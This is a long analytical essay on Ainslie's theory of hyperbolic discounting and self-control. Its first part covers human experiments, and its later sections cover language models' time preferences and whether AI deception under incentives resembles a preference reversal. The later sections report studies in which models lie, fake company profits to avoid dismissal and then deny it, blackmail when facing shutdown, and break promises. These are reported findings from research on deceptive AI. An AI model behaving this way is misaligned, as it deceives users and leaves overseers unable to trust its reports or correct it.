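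Miscalculation could produce some of this growth. Nine dated payments are hard to value, and someone who ignored the dates and compared only the totals would take the $1,000 however long the interval. She would look more patient as the schedule got more complicated. A version of the task without delays, like those Enke and colleagues used for single payments, would help show how much of the effect comes from such shortcuts.

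A later experiment supports the basic effect but not its growth with bundle size. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) gave 302 smokers similar hypothetical choices, about half of them between losses. Bundling made the smokers give more weight to delayed gains and had a larger effect on delayed losses. The result for losses fits Ainslie's extension of the theory to relief, as in the example of the dentist.

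But bundling nine outcomes had no reliably larger effect than bundling three. Stein and colleagues had set the intervals so that, by the hyperbolic formula, a delayed $900 should be worth $450 as one payment, $532 as three and $614 as nine. The smokers valued even the single payment at more than $540 on average. The researchers suggest that their measure was too coarse and left too little room for further increases.

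Stein and colleagues attribute both bundling and preference reversal to the same property of the discount curve, since most of the pairs in a bundle are still distant. The experiments add some evidence that values accumulate across a series, as Ainslie assumes in his arithmetic.

### When later choices stay open

Thinking about a series of choices can make people less patient if they remain free to choose differently later. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental for the coming weekend. The options included highbrow films, which other students had rated as more of a virtue, and lowbrow films, rated as more of a vice. Half expected to choose another film the following week. Of these, 80 percent took a lowbrow film, compared with 57.5 percent of those who expected only one choice.

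Khan and Dhar think the prospect of another choice gave people an excuse to enjoy themselves now and feel less guilty, because they expected to choose something worthier next time. In a separate experiment, people predicted that their later choices would be more virtuous than they turned out to be. Khan and Dhar also found that changing people's beliefs about the later choice changed what they wanted now.

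This is the "just this once" plan from Ainslie's own arithmetic. Believing that an exception today makes later ones more likely is supposed to prevent it, but nothing in the film experiment encouraged that belief, and with only two films, little was at stake. Still, the result counts against the idea that people naturally treat a choice as a precedent whenever they know a similar one is coming.

Kirby and Guastello tried to create the belief directly in 2001. They offered people a series of choices between smaller-sooner (SS) and larger-later (LL) rewards under three conditions:

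- **Forced:** one choice settled the whole series.
- **Free:** participants expected the experimenters to contact them on each later date, when they could choose again.
- **Suggested:** participants had the same freedom, but the instructions added that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time."

The free and suggested conditions differ only in that sentence, so comparing them comes closer to testing Ainslie's bet than comparing forced choices with single ones. Stein and Madden report that the suggestion significantly increased patience about food, but its effect on choices about money was not significant. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and others later ran a similar experiment with smokers and non-smokers. Smokers became more patient about money both when one choice settled the series and when the experimenters only suggested that their present choice predicted later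 ones. Ainslie describes the results of both experiments as undramatic, and notes that the series were short and the rewards small.

Economists have criticised both experiments. Schuhr, in *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, objects that Kirby and Guastello's instructions stated as fact something nobody had established. A participant might also have taken this statement as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Kirby and Guastello also never contacted people to make the later choices. Hofmeyr's team set the amounts on offer according to each person's earlier answers, which could give participants a reason to misstate their preferences.

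Ainslie's theory concerns what people believe, so it is reasonable to tell them that their choice is predictive. But the suggestion may have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people think about the future. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies and found that different methods can reduce discounting, with exercises that direct attention to the future among the most promising. Ainslie also cites an experiment in which people resisted temptation better after thinking of the task as a test of willpower. That fits his theory, but a wish to pass the test would explain the result equally well.

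A better control group would be told that people often choose differently on later occasions. This would draw just as much attention to the future while weakening the link between choices. If Ainslie is right, this group should be less patient than people told that their current choice predicts later ones. The two groups should be about equally patient if patience comes from thinking about the future instead.

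### Two choices on one screen

Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, tried to meet the economists' standards by using real money and no deception. They gave 230 students choices between a smaller payment of $10 to $300 and a larger one 28 days later. Some students saw only one pair at a time, with the smaller payment due that day, the next day or in 35 days. Others saw two or three pairs side by side, with the first starting that day and the rest following at 35-day intervals. In the free version, they could choose the smaller payment in one pair and the larger in another. In the forced version, they had to make the same choice in every pair.

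Students who saw single pairs of payments tended to choose the larger, later one more often when both payments were further away, as a hyperbolic discounter would. Those who saw several pairs and could choose freely made almost the same choices whether the payments were near or far. A statistical model that divides choices between exponential and hyperbolic discounting put the estimated share of exponential choices at 29.5 percent for single pairs and 73.7 percent for several. Ainslie and colleagues, who fitted the model, conclude that the students who saw several pairs bundled their choices.

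The students became more consistent, but apparently no more patient. The estimated discount rates were somewhat higher with several pairs, though the increase could easily be due to chance. Bundling as Ainslie describes it should make people more patient as well as more consistent, because it should bring today's choice into line with the patient preference they have about later ones.

The design also removes the uncertainty the bet depends on. A student who sees both pairs on one screen settles the later choice now, so she doesn't need to use today's choice to predict it. She is like the smoker whose future the angel has already fixed. If only self-prediction restrained her, she should take the money today and choose to wait in the later pair. Few students seem to have done this, so the others must have had some other reason for treating the pairs alike. They may have preferred to look consistent,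 or found it easier to give the same answer twice.

To test the bet, the experimenters would have had to let the students make the second choice 35 days later. They could then have compared students who expected the second choice with students who didn't, as Khan and Dhar did with films.

### Whether people expect one choice to predict the next

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, measured the kind of expectations that Ainslie's bet requires. Participants in Munich had two opportunities, about a week apart, to complete up to 40 screens of a dull task, such as dragging sliders to set positions. They earned more for each batch they finished and could stop at any time. In the analysis, 20 or more screens count as high effort.

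Before either session, participants estimated the chance of each combination of high and low effort. These estimates show how well a person expects her first choice to predict her second. If she thinks high effort in the second session is equally likely after low or high effort in the first, her *p* equals her *q* in the bet.

The task tempted people to stop early. Of the 168 people in the analysis, 70 percent chose a target of at least 20 screens for the first session, knowing that their choice might bind them, but only 54 percent completed that many. Effort in the first session also strongly predicted effort in the second. Of those who put in high effort the first time, 73.3 percent did so again, compared with 9.0 percent of the rest.

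Participants had barely expected this. The table gives the chance of high effort in the second session for the 152 participants whose estimates allowed the calculation.

| | Low effort in first session | High effort in first session |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before either session | 37.3% | 79.4% |
| Estimate they should have expected to make after that first session | 29.6% | 80.6% |
| Estimate they made after it | 17.8% | 83.8% |
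| Share who put in high effort | 7.4% | 75.3% |

The first group's initial estimates implied that a lazy first session should lower their confidence by about 8 percentage points, but it fell by almost 20. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann calculate that experience improved people's predictions eight times as much as those people had expected. People drew sensible conclusions from what they had done, even when the second session involved a different task. In the published version, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) conclude that such learning would eventually eliminate people's overoptimism about their effort.

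That is a difficulty for Ainslie's account, because a person has to see what is at stake before she chooses. If she realises only after a lazy session that it was a bad sign for the next one, it is too late to keep her working. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that people who underestimate this connection may fail to use the kind of self-control Ainslie describes.

Ainslie replies that nobody had told the participants to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions. This is a fair point about an experiment with sliders, since a participant who does 15 screens instead of 25 earns only a little less money and may not feel that she has broken any rule. But the reply fits poorly with his claim that precedents can emerge without an explicit rule, from a vague awareness that one will probably go on doing what one does now. The participants had little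 of that awareness. If self-prediction works only once someone has made a resolution, Ainslie needs to explain how making one changes what that person expects to do.

The gap between 73.3 and 9.0 percent also overstates what any one participant had at stake, because it comes partly from lasting differences in how easily people bear such work. Forcing herself through 20 screens would not turn a woman into someone who finds it easy. Holton's distinction between signs and causes applies here too, since the experiment shows that first choices are informative but doesn't establish how much one choice changes the next.

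The same method could test Ainslie's theory more directly. Researchers could recruit people who have resolved to give up smoking or to exercise, and ask them in advance how likely they are to keep their resolution after a success and after a lapse. Those who report a larger difference should keep it more often, even among people who are equally confident overall.

### After a lapse

A person who gives in after a period of abstinence often loses much of her confidence that she can resist the next temptation. Psychologists call this the abstinence violation effect and have described it in drinkers, smokers, dieters and binge eaters. Ainslie regards it as the most obvious sign that resolve depends on what people expect themselves to do.

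Many recovering alcoholics believe instead that a lapse works chemically, with a single drink setting off an irresistible craving because of a biological susceptibility. Maisto, Lauerman and Adesso tested this in 1977 by separating what people drank from what they thought they were drinking. In Ainslie's summary, craving followed the belief that one had drunk alcohol rather than the alcohol itself.

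Unlike the case of Monterosso's angel, this experiment varies the belief separately from the drug. It is good evidence against a purely chemical explanation, but it doesn't show that lost confidence caused the craving. Someone who thinks she is drinking vodka may want more because she expects to enjoy its effects, or because she has always heard that one drink leads to another.

The loss of confidence is also easy to explain without Ainslie's theory. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the drinker learns from the lapse that her will is weak. On Holton's view, she has given up her resolution, so it no longer restrains her. She may also just be forecasting sensibly. The participants in Munich who put in low effort cut their estimates by half, though they had probably made no resolution. People often lapse under strain, and that strain could also lower their confidence and cause the next lapse.

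Ainslie's account is distinctive in claiming that the prospect of losing confidence keeps a person abstinent before any lapse. Evidence about how people feel after a lapse can't establish that. Researchers would have to measure how much damage people who are still abstaining expect a lapse to do, and then see whether those who expect more damage hold out longer. They could also test whether a lapse with a good excuse does less harm than one without, when the person has consumed the same amount. Ainslie's theory and Bénabou and Tirole's both predict that it would, whereas a chemical explanation gives no reason to expect a difference.

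### Smokers without an urge

Ainslie's examples of effortless resolve, smokers who feel no urge on the Sabbath or during flights, come from studies by Dar and colleagues. If craving depended only on time without nicotine, it should have grown as the Sabbath went on. The discount curve alone doesn't explain the findings either. A Sabbath-observant smoker could light a cigarette as quickly on Saturday as on Friday, so the delay is the same, yet she is tempted only on Friday. Ainslie's explanation is that she is certain she won't smoke on Saturday, so the cigarette doesn't arouse her appetite and she has no excuse to debate with herself.

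The flight attendants' experience suggests that certainty can quiet a craving even when it comes from a ban. The Sabbath smokers' rule is only partly personal. They share it with family and neighbours who would notice a breach, and they may believe that God forbids smoking that day. Ainslie answers that religious people choose and maintain these incentives themselves. That may be true of their faith as a whole, but it leaves open whether they keep the rule for fear of weakening it or because they think smoking on the Sabbath is wrong.

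Holton's account fits the Sabbath smokers at least as well. They settled the question long ago and don't reopen it each Saturday. Ainslie also expects people to stop weighing the stakes of a long-kept rule, so both accounts predict the same calm behaviour. The accounts differ about what would happen if a smoker learned that one cigarette this Saturday would not affect her later observance. On Ainslie's account, she would lose much of her reason to abstain, and the urge should return. On Holton's account, learning this would give her no reason to abandon her resolution unless she had made it only to protect her later observance. She could go on refusing without feeling tempted.

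## How language models trade sooner rewards against later ones

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to generate text. Since about 2023, researchers have asked them the questions about money and delay that psychologists ask people. A model can't spend the money and doesn't live through the delay, so its "preference" is only a pattern in its answers. That pattern could still be hyperbolic and change as a reward comes near.

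### A curve from single answers

The clearest hyperbola comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values implicit in models' choices. Each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbola closely fitted the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential fitted them poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse.

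*Utility Engineering* infers that larger models give considerable weight to the future. A hyperbolic curve doesn't establish that, because it can still discount the future steeply. With *k* at 1 per month, $1,000 in a year would be worth only $77 today. The comparison also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend with size applies only to the models that remained.

A model would also produce a hyperbola if it calculated the later sum with simple interest. Under the hyperbolic formula, the later sum that matches $1,000 is 1,000 × (1 + *kD*), which rises by the same number of dollars for every month of delay. If a model requires an extra 5 percent for waiting one month, for example, the sum rises by $50 a month. Exponential discounting corresponds to compound interest, so the monthly increase would grow with the delay.

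| Delay | Sum required, simple interest | Sum required, compound interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| 1 year | $1,600 | $1,796 |
| 5 years | $4,000 | $18,679 |

A model that added a fixed amount for each month of delay would look exactly hyperbolic without giving any special weight to the present. Enke and colleagues' mirrors, which pay a reduced sum immediately, would be a useful check. If a model's answers to the mirrors followed the same curve, miscalculation would be the more likely explanation.

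Not every study has found an orderly discount curve. A model that discounts regularly should choose the later payment more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices lacked this pattern, including those of several models that reason in writing before they answer.

Even GPT-4o looks erratic on a different task. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list, and each model named the first question at which it would switch to waiting. GPT-4o's answers varied so much that Mazyaki and colleagues compare it to a random number generator, while xAI's Grok-3 gave the same answer in every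 trial. GPT-4o could still produce a smooth average curve if its errors cancelled out over many questions, but that curve would poorly predict any single choice.

Mazyaki and colleagues also instructed the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. On their scale, the two instructions could shift a model's discount factor (δ) by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to that limit. GPT-4o discounted later rewards more heavily when told to be future-oriented.

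When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model how it had arrived at its answer, it attributed the answer to "a model of common human decision-making". Such explanations are weak evidence of what produced an answer, but this one is plausible. Companies train these models on text that includes decades of research on discounting, often with the same questions that researchers now ask the models. A hyperbola in a model's answers may therefore reflect what people have written about human choices.

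### Patient or impatient, depending on the question

Early studies found models much less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that a GPT model discounted money by roughly two-thirds for a year's delay, more than people do. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolas to choices over delays of one month to 50 years and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people.

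In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A person's answers give an estimate of *k*. The researchers mainly tested two Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They told each model that it was either a 35-year-old with a stable job or a heroin user in treatment.

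| Who answered | *k* per day | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Human controls | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the models' discount rates as 3 to 8 times lower than those of human controls, or 5 to 8 times lower if the heroin persona is excluded.

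Qwen3-4B looked far less patient when the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay the same and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's choice changed. The median *k* was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire figure and higher than that of the human controls. If one model can be more or less patient than people depending on how researchers ask, the contrast between the early studies and this one doesn't show that models have become more patient.

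Written reasoning changed the results again, in opposite directions for the two models. The search found a switching point for 26 of the 27 questions when Qwen3-4B answered directly, but for only 10 when it first reasoned briefly in writing, because the model often kept choosing the immediate sum however large the later one became. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that the money would be available immediately. That choice would imply a *k* above 2.7 per day, about 200 times the figure for human controls. In Qwen3-8B, written reasoning raised the number of switching points from 8 to 12.

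When Qwen3-8B was given the heroin persona and reasoned in writing, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once, and described waiting as good for impulse control. Real heroin patients were less willing to wait than the controls, so the model seems to have drawn on what people write about recovery instead of how patients choose. The written reasons also don't reliably match the answers. Qwen3-4B once wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later".

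Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that reasoning amplified present bias in the smaller model. Their data can't distinguish present bias from steep impatience, because the earlier payment was immediate in every question. *Utility Engineering* has the same limitation. Mazyaki and colleagues delayed both payments, but used only one pair of dates. Showing even a static reversal requires both a near pair of dates and a far pair, as in the design that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes.

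Researchers can also make a model more or less patient by changing its internal activity. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the activity of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it processed short-term and long-term answers to the same questions. They then added or subtracted the average difference between the two while the model advised a user whether to take money now or after a delay, which ranged from one hour to ten years.

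Without any change, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average, before the model recommended waiting. A strong push towards the short term raised this to 8.34, and an equally strong push towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. Mráz and Shenk caution that the difference they added may reflect more than time, since their long-term answers also tended to be more abstract. Still, the experiment shows that a model's choice between two rewards can flip while both dates stay fixed, as a person's can at the smell of smoke.

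### An investment that can't pay out in time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. Each of 30 models answered 960 questions about two investments, one paying $20,000 in six months and the other $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some questions specified when the result would matter. If that was in one, two or five years, only the smaller investment could pay out in time.

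A later version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year investment in 47 to 53 percent of these cases. The model was picking whichever option came first, so it almost always changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order. An experimenter who looked only at the average over both orders might have concluded that the model was guessing or was indifferent between the investments.

At least 95 percent of the time, several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the investment that could pay out by the deadline. The larger investment paid out in exactly ten years, so it was correct to take the smaller one for any shorter deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models did this by applying a crude ten-year cutoff. To tell a fixed cutoff from an understanding of the problem, the researchers would have to change the payout date and see whether the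 cutoff changes with it. The smaller Claude models' choices offer some support for the researchers' suspicion, since these models often chose by position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away and both investments could pay out.

This part of the test concerns planning more than discounting. The questions without a deadline are slightly more informative about patience. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year investment 62.5 percent of the time when it paid $100,000, and every time when it paid $300,000 or more. Waiting ten years for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 in six months returns about 18 percent a year, so sometimes choosing the earlier payment isn't unreasonable.

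### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Two related experiments more closely resemble trying to keep a resolution, because they offer the same model a choice repeatedly. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted Mischel's marshmallow experiment for eight models. At each of 20 steps, described as minutes, a model could take one marshmallow and stop, or wait. If it waited until the end, it got two. The models took the single marshmallow in about one in six of the 84,540 runs.

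The smaller reward was always available immediately, while the larger one came closer with every step. With *r* minutes left, a hyperbolic discounter values waiting at 2/(1+*kr*) and giving in at 1, so she waits if *k* is below 1/*r*. That limit is 0.05 per minute with 20 minutes left and 0.1 with 10 minutes left. Waiting becomes more attractive as time passes under both hyperbolic and exponential discounting. Anyone whose discount function stays the same should therefore either give in at the start or wait to the end.

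Models gave in most often at the first opportunity, in about 6 percent of runs, which fits hyperbolic discounting. But two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, also became more likely to give in during the last six minutes. Discounting can't explain why a model would wait for a quarter of an hour and then stop just before the larger reward. The models' written reasons mentioned tiredness much more often at this stage. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that anything had been depleted, and think the models were most likely reproducing the way people write about self-control.

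Most of the temptation seems to have come from the instructions. In some runs, they described the model as a child, an adult or an older person, or as craving sweets. The odds of giving in at any step were almost nine times as high for a "child" as for an "adult". When the instructions gave no age and no attitude to sweets, the model held out to the end in nearly every run.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of the task with one small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model took the marshmallow at once in 12.5 percent of runs and waited to the end in 75.9 percent. Requiring it to question itself before each decision raised the odds of giving in by 42 percent, although the researchers had expected this to make it wait more reliably. Across the eight models, the same requirement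 raised the odds by 10 percent. The result resembles Holton's warning about reconsidering a resolution under temptation, but these models had made no resolution, and the extra instructions may simply have made the task more confusing.

No published study appears to have asked a model to choose between two future rewards and then repeated the question, within one long task, as both rewards came nearer. Mazyaki et al. and Rios-Sialer et al. both list longer interactions as future work. An experimenter could ask a model at the start of a task to choose between 60 points at step 100 and 100 points at step 110, then ask again at intervals until step 100. In a comparison group, the model would do the same amount of work before each question, but both rewards would still be far away. If the model switched to the smaller reward only when that reward was close, the length of the conversation couldn't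 explain the switch.

The harder problem is finding something that works as a reward for a model at a particular moment. Points have the same weakness as money in experiments on people, because a point is worth no more at step 100 than at step 110. A model that follows an instruction to collect as many points as possible should always choose the larger number of points, whatever its discount function would otherwise be.

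## Is an AI model's deception under pressure a preference reversal?

Rewards and threats in a language model's instructions can change what it does, even if rewards such as points are worth nothing to it. A model that accurately reports a failed task under routine instructions may report success when the instructions add that it will be replaced if it fails. If someone later asks about the same facts with nothing at stake, it may give the true answer again. Cheever's drinking followed a similar pattern, in that he felt guilty at three in the morning and drank whiskey at noon.

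The comparison is strongest if honesty counts as the larger-later reward (LL). A false report can bring an immediate reward, such as a bonus or an escape from dismissal, while the benefits of being trustworthy come later and accumulate over many tasks. Threats fit the comparison too, because Ainslie counts relief as a reward. If a model preferred honesty when the immediate reward was still far off, but deception when it was near, Ainslie's account of temptation might apply to it, and so might remedies such as committing in advance.

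In an early experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in 2023, a trading agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 hid insider trading under pressure. Later experiments were larger and better controlled.

### Denying what the model knows

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to distinguish lying from ignorance. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 percent in 2020. The experimenters first put the model in a situation that favours a false statement, such as drafting a press release. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree with one another but contradict the statement, they count the statement as a lie.

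Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. None of those they reported in detail was openly honest in more than 46 percent of the examples, though the other responses included evasions as well as lies. The ten published lying rates ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but tended to lie more often.

The neutral questions show what a model treats as true, but not whether it prefers to be honest, let alone whether it has resolved to be. Many of the pressured versions also do more than tempt the model to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types, one of which includes a partial draft containing falsehoods for the model to continue, while another explicitly requests misinformation. A model that complies is following a request that the neutral question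 didn't contain.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) avoids that problem with a benchmark called KnownLieBench. Each model plays a customer-service agent. Before the conversation, it reads the policy and the customer's record and states what the customer is owed, for example a refund to her card. Only cases it gets right count towards its score. In the conversation, it has a private business objective that favours keeping the money, but nobody tells it to lie.

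The 18 models lied in about 24 percent of cases on average when the instructions did not tell them to deny the entitlement. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. When the instructions told the models to deny the entitlement, the average rose to about 69 percent.

This is good evidence that an incentive can lead a model to deny something it has just stated correctly. But its earlier statement was about a refund, and the incentive came afterwards. The patient exponential discounter who gave in to the smell of smoke changed her choice in the same way, though her discounting had not changed.

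In the same study, researchers also used the internal activity of two models to estimate how far each leaned towards "yes" over "no" on whether the customer was entitled to the remedy, across 16 separate scenarios. When the customer asked, the estimates were similar whether the instructions called for honesty or denial. By the time the model began its answer, they were lower under instructions to deny. Judgment shift might produce this pattern, but a model that was simply about to write "no" would produce it too.

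### Threats, bonuses and deadlines

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an approaching threat. It built on earlier studies, including Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, in which models facing shutdown or replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail. Lu and colleagues made each of four models the financial manager of a company and gave it five years of accounts. In the instructions, they warned it that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and told it that its work might not be fully monitored. Each model went through the five years five times, so the four models together produced 20 reports for each year.

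| Year | Company's result | Reports with a faked profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | loss | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | loss | 10 of 20 |
| 2024 | loss | 14 of 20 |

The models could have become more deceptive as dismissal approached without discounting the future hyperbolically. They had no loss to hide in the first two years, and each further loss made dismissal more likely as well as closer, so even a model that gave no extra weight to near events would have more reason to hide a third loss than a first. The models also showed nothing like Cheever's remorse. When Lu and colleagues asked about the falsified records, three of the four models denied having changed them, even after seeing the evidence.

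Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, controlled the circumstances more tightly. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks with the same facts, files and tools in both versions, but the second version added a threat, a reward, a lack of checks or a conflict between goals as an inducement to deceive. Across nine models, the inducements raised the rate of deception by an average of 41.6 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2.2 to 36.8 percent on tasks that required tools, and Grok 4.5's rose from 3.1 to 99.6 percent on long tasks. A low rate under neutral conditions was therefore a poor predictor of the rate under an inducement.

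Rewards produced more deception than threats and other kinds of pressure in most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested with tools. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also wrote neutral, reward and pressure versions of the same tasks, this time in software engineering. They gave seven models requests with impossible requirements and counted how often a model recognised the problem but presented the request as achievable. The rate was 49.9 percent even in the neutral version. Rewards and pressure affected deception, but by a different amount when users openly asked for help in misleading someone. Both studies varied what was at stake but not how long the model would have to wait for it.

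Pressure from a deadline involves time, as hyperbolic discounting does. *BazaarBench* (2026) had models trade with one another in a simulated second-hand market. With a deadline, the share of completed purchases linked to certain failures by the seller rose from 14 to 19 percent. In 161 of the 170 such purchases, the seller had promised the same item to another buyer, which is a broken promise in the ordinary sense. But only the agents with a deadline had targets to meet, so the experiment doesn't show that the deadline itself caused the increase.

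In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied when they put AI models under pressure. The models carried out everyday jobs involving email, shopping and payments, and a separate model compared their final reports with the record of what had happened. For one experiment, the researchers chose 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authoritative-looking notice at the start. When they reran the tasks with the notice delayed by two turns, the model deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs.

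Part of that drop probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. They chose only tasks in which the model had deceived the user, and rerunning those tasks under identical conditions would probably have produced some honest reports. The results for the longest delays are weak evidence, because many runs finished before the notice arrived. Even without these problems, the experiment would not test discounting, because moving the notice changes when the model learns of a demand, not how far away a known payoff is.

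### Four requirements

A model's change of behaviour resembles the smoker's only if it meets four requirements. The same model must first have preferred honesty or committed itself to it, and must later face the same options. Only the options' nearness in time may have changed. The first preference must also return once the temptation has passed, because otherwise the change of preference wasn't temporary.

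| Experiment | Earlier preference or commitment | Same options later | Only nearness changes | First preference returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | no, only a belief | no | no, adds a situation or request | not tested |
| KnownLieBench | no, only knowledge | no | no, adds an incentive | not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | no | no, profits become losses | no, dismissal becomes likelier | no, most models kept denying |
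| Xu and colleagues | no, separate runs | yes | no, adds an inducement | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | no, separate runs | yes | no, moves a notice | not tested |

None of these experiments records a commitment by the model itself, but *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Groups of five models played ten rounds of simple games. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, saw the other announcements and then acted. Each model therefore made its own promise and later faced the same options.

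The models often broke their promises. In a game where diners split the bill equally, GPT-5.2 broke its promise 96.7 percent of the time. But in the games with the most promise-breaking, the models had already planned in private to break more than 90 percent of the promises they broke. In those cases they resemble the smoker who tells her husband she wants to stop without meaning it. Their actions matched their plans, so there was no earlier preference for keeping the promise.

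GPT-5.2 behaved differently in a game called the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It had planned only 4.5 percent of its broken promises. In 27.9 percent of all cases, it planned and announced one thing and then did another, which is the closest match to a lapse in any of these experiments. But it had seen the other players' announcements before it acted, and if someone else had promised to volunteer, its own sacrifice might have become unnecessary. A change of mind after such news isn't impulsive by Ainslie's definition. Its rate of promise-breaking also rose from 10 percent in the first round to at least 33 percent by the fifth, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to exploit the other players' willingness to volunteer.

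*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which nine models played one-off games. The models broke public promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were doing so. But the experimenters had assigned the promises, to give every model the same opportunities, so a model that broke one was not going back on a resolution it had made.

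### Explanations without a change of preference

Training may have taught a model to behave differently in different situations. Its answers would then change with the situation while anything that deserves to be called its preference stayed the same. The size of the differences between tasks supports this. With inducements, Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36 percent of Xu and colleagues' tool tasks and 68 percent of their coding tasks, while DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81 percent of the tool tasks and 22 percent of the coding tasks. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 83 percent of the long tasks with inducements, yet Zhang and colleagues found no deception in any of the 472 Opus 5 runs that received a verdict in their benchmark. The two benchmarks used different judges as well as different tasks, so some of this gap may come from differences in what they counted as deception.

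Xu and colleagues also added inducements one after another to tasks that already offered a reward. With the reward alone, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7 percent of cases. With all four kinds of inducement together, it deceived in 19.3 percent, and its refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. If each inducement merely made the smaller-sooner reward larger, deception should have increased. More likely, the combined inducements looked like manipulation, and the model had learned in training to refuse in such cases. The experiment covered one model and one order of inducements, but its result is hard to reconcile with a simple account of temptation.

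A model's stated values may also never have matched its conduct. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with their choices in concrete situations and found that the two were inconsistently related. For several traits, a higher self-rating generally went with less of the behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) responded to this kind of gap by having 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model's statement in favour of honesty is therefore poor evidence that it once preferred honesty, as a preference reversal requires. The smoker's resolution on Sunday is also partly a statement, but she may throw away her cigarettes too, which is evidence of her preference beyond what she says.

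Role-play is harder to test. Language models learn from fiction as well as from records of what people do, and threatened machines with secrets are common in fiction. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues presented models with 1,000 dilemmas between ethical conduct and self-preservation. They asked the models to make a choice in both a "superficial thought" that users would see and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 percent of its inner ones.

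Lu and colleagues treat the inner thought as evidence of what the model would really do. That seems hasty, because asking for a hidden thought encourages the model to write a character with something to hide. The model also produced both thoughts in a single answer, so the difference between them isn't a change over time.

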